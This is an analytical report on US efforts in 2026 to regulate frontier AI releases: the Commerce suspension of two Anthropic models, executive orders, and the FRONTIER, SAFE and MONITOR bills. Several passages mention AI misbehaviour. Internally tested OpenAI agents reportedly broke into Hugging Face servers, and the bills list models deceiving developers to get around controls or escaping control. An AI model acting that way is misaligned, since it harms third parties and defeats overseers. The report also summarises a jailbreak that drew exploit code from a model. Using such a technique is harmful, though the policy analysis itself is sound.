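# Designing a regulator that announces in advance which frontier AI capabilities may be released

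## How release standards became an issue in 2026

A release standard for AI sets out in advance the requirements a model must meet before people outside the company that built it may use it. Regulators have long applied such standards to medicines and aircraft. As of 4 December 2026, US federal law had none for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Congress was considering several bills and drafts that would create a federal agency to write and apply such standards, but had enacted none of them. A developer can release a model by hosting it for customers over the internet, by giving access to a few chosen users, or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led to the shutdown of two models three days after their launch, which made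 it a practical question who may stop a release and on what stated grounds.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The San Francisco company Anthropic launched two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, the measures that limit misuse. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

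At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that night that the Commerce Department had relied on national security export controls. Under those controls, giving a foreign person access to a controlled technology within the United States can count as an export (a "deemed export"), so the directive in effect required Anthropic to seek an export licence for each foreign user. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes' notice. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. The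 law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export control authority of this kind.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and by that evening officials had offered only verbal evidence. The reported trigger was a paper by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic answered that other public models could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders backed that claim in an open letter. An unnamed senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," according to a Politico report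 quoted by the Atlantic Council. That account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, and because the government published neither its evidence nor its reasoning, outsiders cannot tell which is more accurate.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same test to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure and wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The company had an obvious interest in saying so that week, but it repeated the call for binding rules after it got its models back.

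Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Commerce allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. Its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day. The controls had lasted eighteen days and the public outage nineteen.

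The terms are known only from what the two sides chose to disclose. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved US organisations. Anthropic announced a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. It also promised government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power for government testing. Commerce often explains its export restrictions publicly in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It published no such explanation for this settlement, so another developer could not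 tell from the settlement what would keep its own model on the market.

### Evaluations and safeguards

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Tests of ability depend on elicitation, which means using tools, prompting or further training to draw out a model's full skill. If testers put too little effort into elicitation, they will underestimate what the model can do. Testers usually check safeguards by red-teaming, which means attacking them as a misuser would. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

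The safeguards at issue in June were mainly classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests or answers that look like harmful hacking work. Anthropic had deliberately set them to refuse a band of requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who slipped a little way past the filter would still find only harmless tasks on the other side. It placed the Amazon technique inside this safety margin. Officials evidently took it more seriously, and there was no common scale on which to compare the two judgements. Anthropic said as much afterwards and, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, began to draft one. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

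- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many distinct offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort turns it into an attack;
- how easily someone can find it.

The outline did not include a score at which a government should step in, and the company that led the drafting had just lost access to its own product. But an agency would need a similar outline before it could announce which kinds of safeguard failure justify withdrawing a model.

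Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards on the same underlying model, because it went only to users the government had approved. Officials were therefore judging capabilities, safeguards and users together. A standard based only on what a model can do would have had to treat the two products alike.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which took the opposite approach. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sixty days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

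One was a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that designation, and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask whether a model still under development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

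The order's 30-day period runs before a model's release to "other trusted partners", so it could end well before the public sees the model, although commentators often describe it as a review before public release. The order also sets no end point for whatever follows, and no consequence if the government has not finished.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what section 3 itself authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's control over exports, so federal officials could still use those powers to hold up a release. The order and the June directive were therefore legally compatible, though they fitted together badly as policy.

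The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identified gaps in a voluntary scheme: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risk. It also noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that voluntary participation also had limits. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported on 1 July that OpenAI had also faced a request, in its case to limit the new model to vetted partners. The staged rollout lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy found no published criteria for the review and no legal basis for it, only government pressure and companies' probable judgment that resisting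 would hurt them more than complying. When she wrote in early August, around 100 organisations had approved access, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them. The delay did not rest on a formal order, so OpenAI had nothing to appeal against. The request came only days after the Anthropic shutdown and would have carried weight even without any mention of penalties.

The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework was still undisclosed on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns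 which models it covers and whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's headline calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. No report of the framework's publication had appeared by early December.

There is a fair case for keeping the tests secret, because publishing a set of hacking benchmarks would help developers train to the test and show adversaries what the NSA looks for. But the threshold need not be secret too. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades set public cut-offs, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

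Less information now comes from the civilian side of government too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, had stopped publishing its research by the autumn, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The office has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

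### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next steps again relied on agreement with companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A second executive order, issued the same day, told agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised the commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president spoke at the ceremony in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

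On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. Its charter calls for a response to AI threats that avoids overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has rejected a pause on more advanced models and has said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can deal with harms.

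The Force has made two sets of requests so far. In mid-October it told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, citing a White House statement, reports that Force members met the signatories on 3 December and agreed dates with them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

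These are specific tasks with dates, but Trump set up the Force without an act of Congress, and the Accord carries no legal penalty. The commitments also concern how a company supervises itself. None of them names a capability that a model must not have, or a safeguard that it must have, at release.

### Statutes, rules, guidance and executive orders

A statute is a law passed by Congress. It binds companies and agencies until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency makes a rule, or regulation, under authority granted by a statute. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers the main ones and issues a final text, which binds companies much as the statute does. People affected by the rule can challenge it in court. Guidance is an agency's published explanation of how it interprets its rules or what it considers good practice, and departing from it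 is not in itself illegal.

On 16 October, NIST (the standards institute to which CAISI belongs), the NSA and CISA issued guidance listing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The guidance includes tight limits on network access and a risk assessment before each training run, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Executive orders are instructions from the president to the executive branch, not laws that apply to everyone. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the renaming order, observes that the order changes no statute and imposes no obligations on private parties, and that only Congress can alter the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. A later president can also cancel an order at once. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20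 January 2025, his first day back in office. A company planning a model that will take a year or more to build and sell can therefore put little weight on a standard that rests on an executive order.

The June directive was binding because it drew on powers that Commerce already held, but it was addressed to a single company and was not based on any published criterion. It therefore fits none of these descriptions neatly. Anthropic bore the burdens of regulation without the advance notice that a rule would have given.

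### What a statute would have to settle

De Mooy proposed judging the secret framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer a few plain questions about it. Much the same questions apply to a release statute.

The statute must first say whom and what it covers. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer has to ask about each model to find out whether it is covered. De Mooy's test is stricter, because it requires that the company be able to predict the answer before a training run ends. The statute must also say what it forbids. The objection in June was to a gap in the safeguards of a model already on sale, and a ban on releasing models above some level of hacking ability might not have covered it. Finally, the statute must say how to test for what it forbids, since Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from the same Amazon report.

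It is also unsettled who would make the decision. The NSA's director designates covered models, Commerce issued the June directive, CAISI tests models but has no power to restrict them, and the SI Force now coordinates. Any of these, or a new agency, could decide, and the choice affects how much of the reasoning the public sees. The order sets a 30-day period but includes no rule for what happens when it ends. A statute could either allow the model's release at that point or withhold it, and that default would determine who bears the consequences of a slow agency.

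A developer that thinks a decision is wrong cannot sue under Executive Order 14409, which includes the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, with a new classifier and a list of promises. A smaller company without dozens of engineers to spare for the talks might have waited much longer.

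## The bills that would create a federal regulator

The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, all proposals before Congress in early December 2026, would each create a regulator for frontier models in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. They write that MONITOR requires approval before each release, SAFE has the government set safety standards and lets it block dangerous models, and FRONTIER is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Their summary is reasonable, but it describes FRONTIER as its sponsor revised it in November. The July version provided for binding rules only about the safety plans that companies write, and it would have overridden some state laws.

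### The 2024 bill for a safety review office

Senators had proposed federal review of new models well before the dispute over Fable 5. On 19 December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, and four colleagues (another Republican, two Democrats and an independent) introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended without passing it. Its review procedure is still useful to follow step by step because it shows how a release review could be written into law.

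Commerce was to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within 180 days of enactment, under an official whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. A model fell under the office's authority if it met three conditions:

- its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations by which the industry measures the size of a training run;
- it was either a broadly capable general-purpose model or one designed for outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
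- users in the United States could get access to it.

Every two years the Commerce Secretary would recommend any changes to this definition, based on what models can do, but only Congress could enact them.

The office had a year to design an evaluation. Developers would run it and send the results to the office, which would score them against standard rubrics. The rubrics had to cover whether the model had sufficient safeguards against dangerous outputs. Scoring safeguards as well as ability would have let the office treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently even though they share a model. The evaluation could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it would not have covered a model escaping its developer's control unless the escape also raised one of those risks.

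The evaluation measured a model against a baseline, which the bill defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to any covered frontier model. Anthropic argued in its defence in June that other public models could do the same. Under S. 5616, that defence would have failed if those models were also covered, because the baseline excluded them.

After a developer gave notice of a planned release, the under secretary could open a review and would have 90 days to finish it, plus five to report the result. If the developer had not sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security, the under secretary could prohibit the release but would have to explain the decision. The developer could then ask for a second review, which would take up to 90 days, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would also have 90 days. A company that used both routes in turn could spend about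 nine months in the process, not counting the time it spent preparing its requests. The section on reviews has no rule for when the office misses its deadline.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) grew out of a much larger draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed whole. Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and the safety provisions became a separate bill on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, called the result "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached", which is a fair description if the stick is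 the emergency power in section 8.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, to write the rules, receive reports and license private assessors. Saxena reported that obligations would depend on what a system can do. In the July text they depend on computing power and money:

- Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model before or at release, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
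- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", commission a yearly audit of its compliance, and register with the under secretary.
- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers.

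A frontier AI framework is a company's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The bill requires each plan to explain how the company sets its own risk thresholds, tests models against them, and uses the results to decide on release. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary must issue binding minimum requirements for these plans. Hashim and colleagues are nearly right about "no binding federal safety standards" even for the July text, because the federal rules would govern the plan but the company would still set the risk thresholds for its models.

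An under secretary might argue that a minimum requirement for thresholds can include a minimum threshold, and the bill does not expressly rule that out. But the sponsors describe the rulemaking power as "narrow" in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, and a company challenging such a rule in court would surely quote that description.

The nearest thing to a pass mark is the benchmark that IVOs apply, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an assessor estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model contributes to a $50 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $50 million. If the assessor also expects $5 billion in benefits, the model would pass easily. But nobody has reliable figures for this calculation, and two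 competent assessors could disagree by a factor of a hundred. The formula also allows more useful models to carry more risk, which may be sensible policy but makes the limit hard to predict.

Missing the benchmark does not in itself stop a release. An IVO must report at least every six months, but its reports do not have to coincide with a release. The under secretary can demand an extra assessment after a serious incident or a major change. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on that answer, and the developer must report to the under secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment. Section 5 sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or file these reports, but lists none for missing the benchmark.

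### Blocking, timing and state law in the July text

Under the July text, the government can stop a release only by emergency order. The Commerce Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. An order can also cover a model that is still in training or used only inside the company.

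The Secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need that official's agreement. No other federal official, including the president, could use any other route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the government could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on that ground. It might have tried to argue that it had a different concern, such as foreign access to a sensitive technology.

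The duties would take effect in stages. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the rules for frameworks and for licensing IVOs would be due by 28 December. Large developers would need published frameworks by 1 July 2028. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO one year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. If the agency used its full 180 days to write the rules and then issued a licence at once, that would be the end of 2028 at the earliest. The first assessment could follow as late as mid-2029. The bill sets no such delay for emergency orders, so for at least the first months the government could halt a model for imminent danger before it had published any minimum requirements for preventing it.

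The July text would preempt some state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors had in mind California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to their summary. States would keep general consumer-protection and criminal law, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws protecting children. The June draft was broader and would have displaced state rules on how developers build models, with the preemption expiring after three years unless Congress renewed it. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the bill, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement that Rep. Obernolte's office released.

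The objection is that Congress would replace existing state duties with federal ones that depend on rules nobody has written. A state could still protect minors or punish fraud, but it could not require a stricter audit if the federal one turned out weak.

### Trahan's November revision

By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version still relies on IVOs, still sets no binding federal safety standards, and does not preempt stronger state laws. If so, it reversed section 9 of the July text, which barred new state obligations in its subject areas, even stronger ones. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption from all three bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", and other drafts support that reading. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Senate negotiators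 were still working in September on a text that would override state AI laws. The same draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm.

The revision has also lost its Republican lead. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new bill. That may be partly because the revision drops preemption, which was central to the package he wrote with her, but this is a guess.

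### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November. A discussion draft, bill text circulated for comment before formal introduction, was out by early December. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Beyer was still asking experts and the relevant committees for revisions, so details may change.

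According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal deployment (a developer's own use of its model for real work). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

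The draft would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research. This power is far wider than review at release, because it would apply during a model's development and could limit the next model as well as the current one.

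The sponsors' statement confirms several of these points, including the civil penalties, and calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. But Jacobs mentions only one power to stop a model there, a "targeted emergency authority" for a "serious and immediate danger". A power to block releases of models that miss a standard would be broader, since a model can miss a standard without posing an immediate danger. The two powers also seem to start at different times. Hashim and colleagues write that the Secretary gets emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures take effect after 18 months. They call the delay the draft's biggest problem, but some delay is hard to avoid if the agency must write standards, take comments and hire evaluators who can apply them.

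Maloy said that the bill, a discussion draft, would give companies "clear rules". How clear the rules are will depend on what the agency writes during those 18 months.

### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, appeared in the Senate in the same week as the SAFE draft. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department must approve an advanced model before the developer can release it. IVOs, rather than government testers, would assess the models.

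In September, Schiff asked for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to have them (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). On 8 October he told a technology conference that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for self-regulation to last (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). His point was that a company that spends longer on safety falls behind one that does not, so even well-meaning firms cannot keep to voluntary limits for long. This is a good argument for binding rules in general, but it does not by itself favour approval over published standards with inspections, since both bind every competitor.

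Under an approval requirement, a model stays off the market until the regulator acts, whereas under the July FRONTIER text a developer may release it unless the Secretary has acted. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their description fits how OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but not the legal position, because Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing. A statute would at least give a developer a formal decision to cite.

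### A ban with a licensing department

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a bill that goes further, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which includes systems that can outperform people at most intellectual tasks and, under the bill, systems powerful enough to destroy humanity or take away human control. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would authorise the development of other advanced models and approve them before deployment. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, changed or disabled. Some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

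Companies would have to suspend advanced development until the department had set its safety requirements, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* explains. Under the other bills, companies would continue development while the agency writes the rules. The suspension would put great pressure on the department to finish quickly, and give opponents of AI a reason to want it to be slow. TechRadar also notes that it is hard to say when improvement across many abilities amounts to superintelligence, and a permanent ban would depend on the answer.

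A narrower House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

### The main provisions compared

The table's entries for FRONTIER are based on the July text, except where they mention the revision. The entries for SAFE and MONITOR are based on Hashim and colleagues, and the entry on state law under SAFE is based on the sponsors' statement.

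| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | S. 5616 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; the Commerce Secretary issues emergency orders | New regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI | New regulator in Commerce | AI Safety Review Office in Commerce |
| **Who tests** | Developers, with IVOs assessing the very large ones | Government evaluators inside companies | IVOs | Developers run the office's evaluation; the office reviews the results |
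| **Binding standards** | For company safety plans, not for models | For models, set by the government | Release needs approval | Required evaluation and scoring rubrics, set by the office |
| **When the government can block release** | Imminent catastrophic risk | Model seems unacceptably dangerous | Until it approves the model | Insufficiently mitigated risk to national security |
| **When duties begin** | Company plans after one year; IVO one year after the first suitable licence | Most after 18 months; emergency orders almost at once | No date in Hashim and colleagues | Evaluation and rules due within one year |
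| **State law** | July: overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. November: leaves stronger state laws in place | States may go further | Leaves stronger state laws in place | No section on state law |

The four bills would have affected Anthropic's launch of 9 June very differently. Under FRONTIER, Anthropic would have published its report and launched the same day. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model before Anthropic's own staff could use it for real work. Under MONITOR, the launch would have waited for approval. Under S. 5616, Anthropic would have run the official evaluation and given notice, and the office could then have opened a 90-day review. None of these reviews would have been certain to find the Amazon jailbreak, which pre-launch testing had missed.

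### What the developers have proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI both have their own plans for federal law. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, met criticism, and led the company to promise a revision. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation in a 4,000-word post that he called "an early outline". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarised the proposals:

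- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety testing, with government power to block models that it judges unsafe;
- independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access";
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further;
- possibly, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor.

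The last proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. A company could sell a new model to the public without delay but would have to wait two or three months before using it in its own research. This restriction is nearly the opposite of a rule that controls only release. It would be easy to write into a statute and fairly easy for a developer to plan around, but harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to know what a company's researchers are using every day.

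Amodei rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he says, authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Some AI safety experts argued that the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar responded that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams, a progressive outlet critical of the industry, nevertheless said the plan was more detailed and set firmer limits than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

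Anthropic says it already does much of what Amodei proposes, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This makes the proposal more credible, since the company has accepted some of the burden itself. A law like this would also require smaller changes from Anthropic than from a rival that has done none of this work. The summary gives no values for the safety thresholds, which matter most to a developer wanting to know what would pass.

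OpenAI published its blueprint in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates what appears to be the same plan, and came out that month. The plan it annotates requires CAISI to evaluate a model before release but gives it no power to block deployment. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. The institute objects that the strength of this check depends on CAISI, which would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

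The criticism is sound, though the design has one advantage. A developer would know the latest date it could ship, and a slow or hostile office could not keep a model off the market by doing nothing. But even if the evaluation found a serious danger, the company could still release the model unless another law applied.

The institute also warned about the phrase "critical safety incident". It drew a comparison with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. The July FRONTIER text defines its term better, listing four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk. A jailbreak like Amazon's would not count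 unless it led to one of these.

### How much a developer could predict today

A company that starts planning a model now could not learn from any of these texts what result would let it release the model. Under the July FRONTIER text, it could work out its duties from its computing plans and accounts, and it would know which documents it must publish by launch day and which harms could bring an emergency order. But the bill lets the company choose its thresholds and leaves the content of its plan partly to later rules, while the IVO's test of benefits against risks depends heavily on judgement. The rules must go through public notice and comment, so a developer would at least see drafts before they became binding.

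S. 5616 settled more of the method by specifying the five kinds of risk, the comparison with a world without covered models, and the finding that would justify a ban. But it left the office to decide the size of the baseline and the passing score, and required the office to send its rubrics to Congress within a year. A developer could have started preparing the right kind of evidence on the day the bill passed, but would not have known how much was enough.

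SAFE leaves the contents of its standards to the government agency. A developer planning a model today would have to wait for Congress to pass the bill, and then up to 18 months more for most of its provisions. MONITOR makes the regulator's decision essential, so the value of advance notice would depend on what the regulator had to publish about its grounds for approval. If it approved models without publishing its criteria, a developer would get legal certainty only after paying for the training run.

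The sponsors have a defensible reason for leaving the details to an agency, since Congress is slow and a test score written into a statute could be out of date before the law took effect. But as a result, "binding safety standards" in a summary of SAFE means a power to write standards later.

### Prospects after the November elections

The bills now before Congress lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Sanders has said he will. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They have not agreed on a plan. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their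 authority.

President Trump is the larger obstacle. He has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation in favour of voluntary commitments, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican senators. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

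Some Republicans are sceptical of the industry, and parts of the agenda have wider support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's outlet in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party auditing. These are the parts of the agenda that FRONTIER contains. A bill limited to them would let developers set their own release thresholds.

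## Which developers, models and kinds of release a law covers

Even a law limited to disclosure and audits must define which companies have duties, which of their models count, and which acts trigger those duties, such as selling access to a model or using it internally. Drafts often merge these questions, so a test meant to exempt small companies also exempts a powerful model that nobody has sold yet. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the models behind those agents was unreleased, and several of the coverage clauses written for Congress would not have covered it.

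### Tests for the company

Laws usually separate large developers from small ones by revenue. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at $500 million in the previous calendar year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that this threshold only determines which developers count as "large" and have extra duties. A company with no income still has basic duties if it trains a big enough model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, is less exact and treats developers below the threshold as exempt.

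The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act exempted small companies because it covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The July text moved that threshold to the definition of a large developer, which brought small developers back under the reporting rules.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, but lawmakers like it because it appears in a company's accounts and roughly tracks the company's ability to pay for audits. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion, spends half of it on AI development over three years and sells nothing. It would meet the July FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test but not its $50 million revenue test. The laboratory would have to report on new models and serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety plan or undergo a yearly audit, because the bill requires those only of developers that meet both tests.

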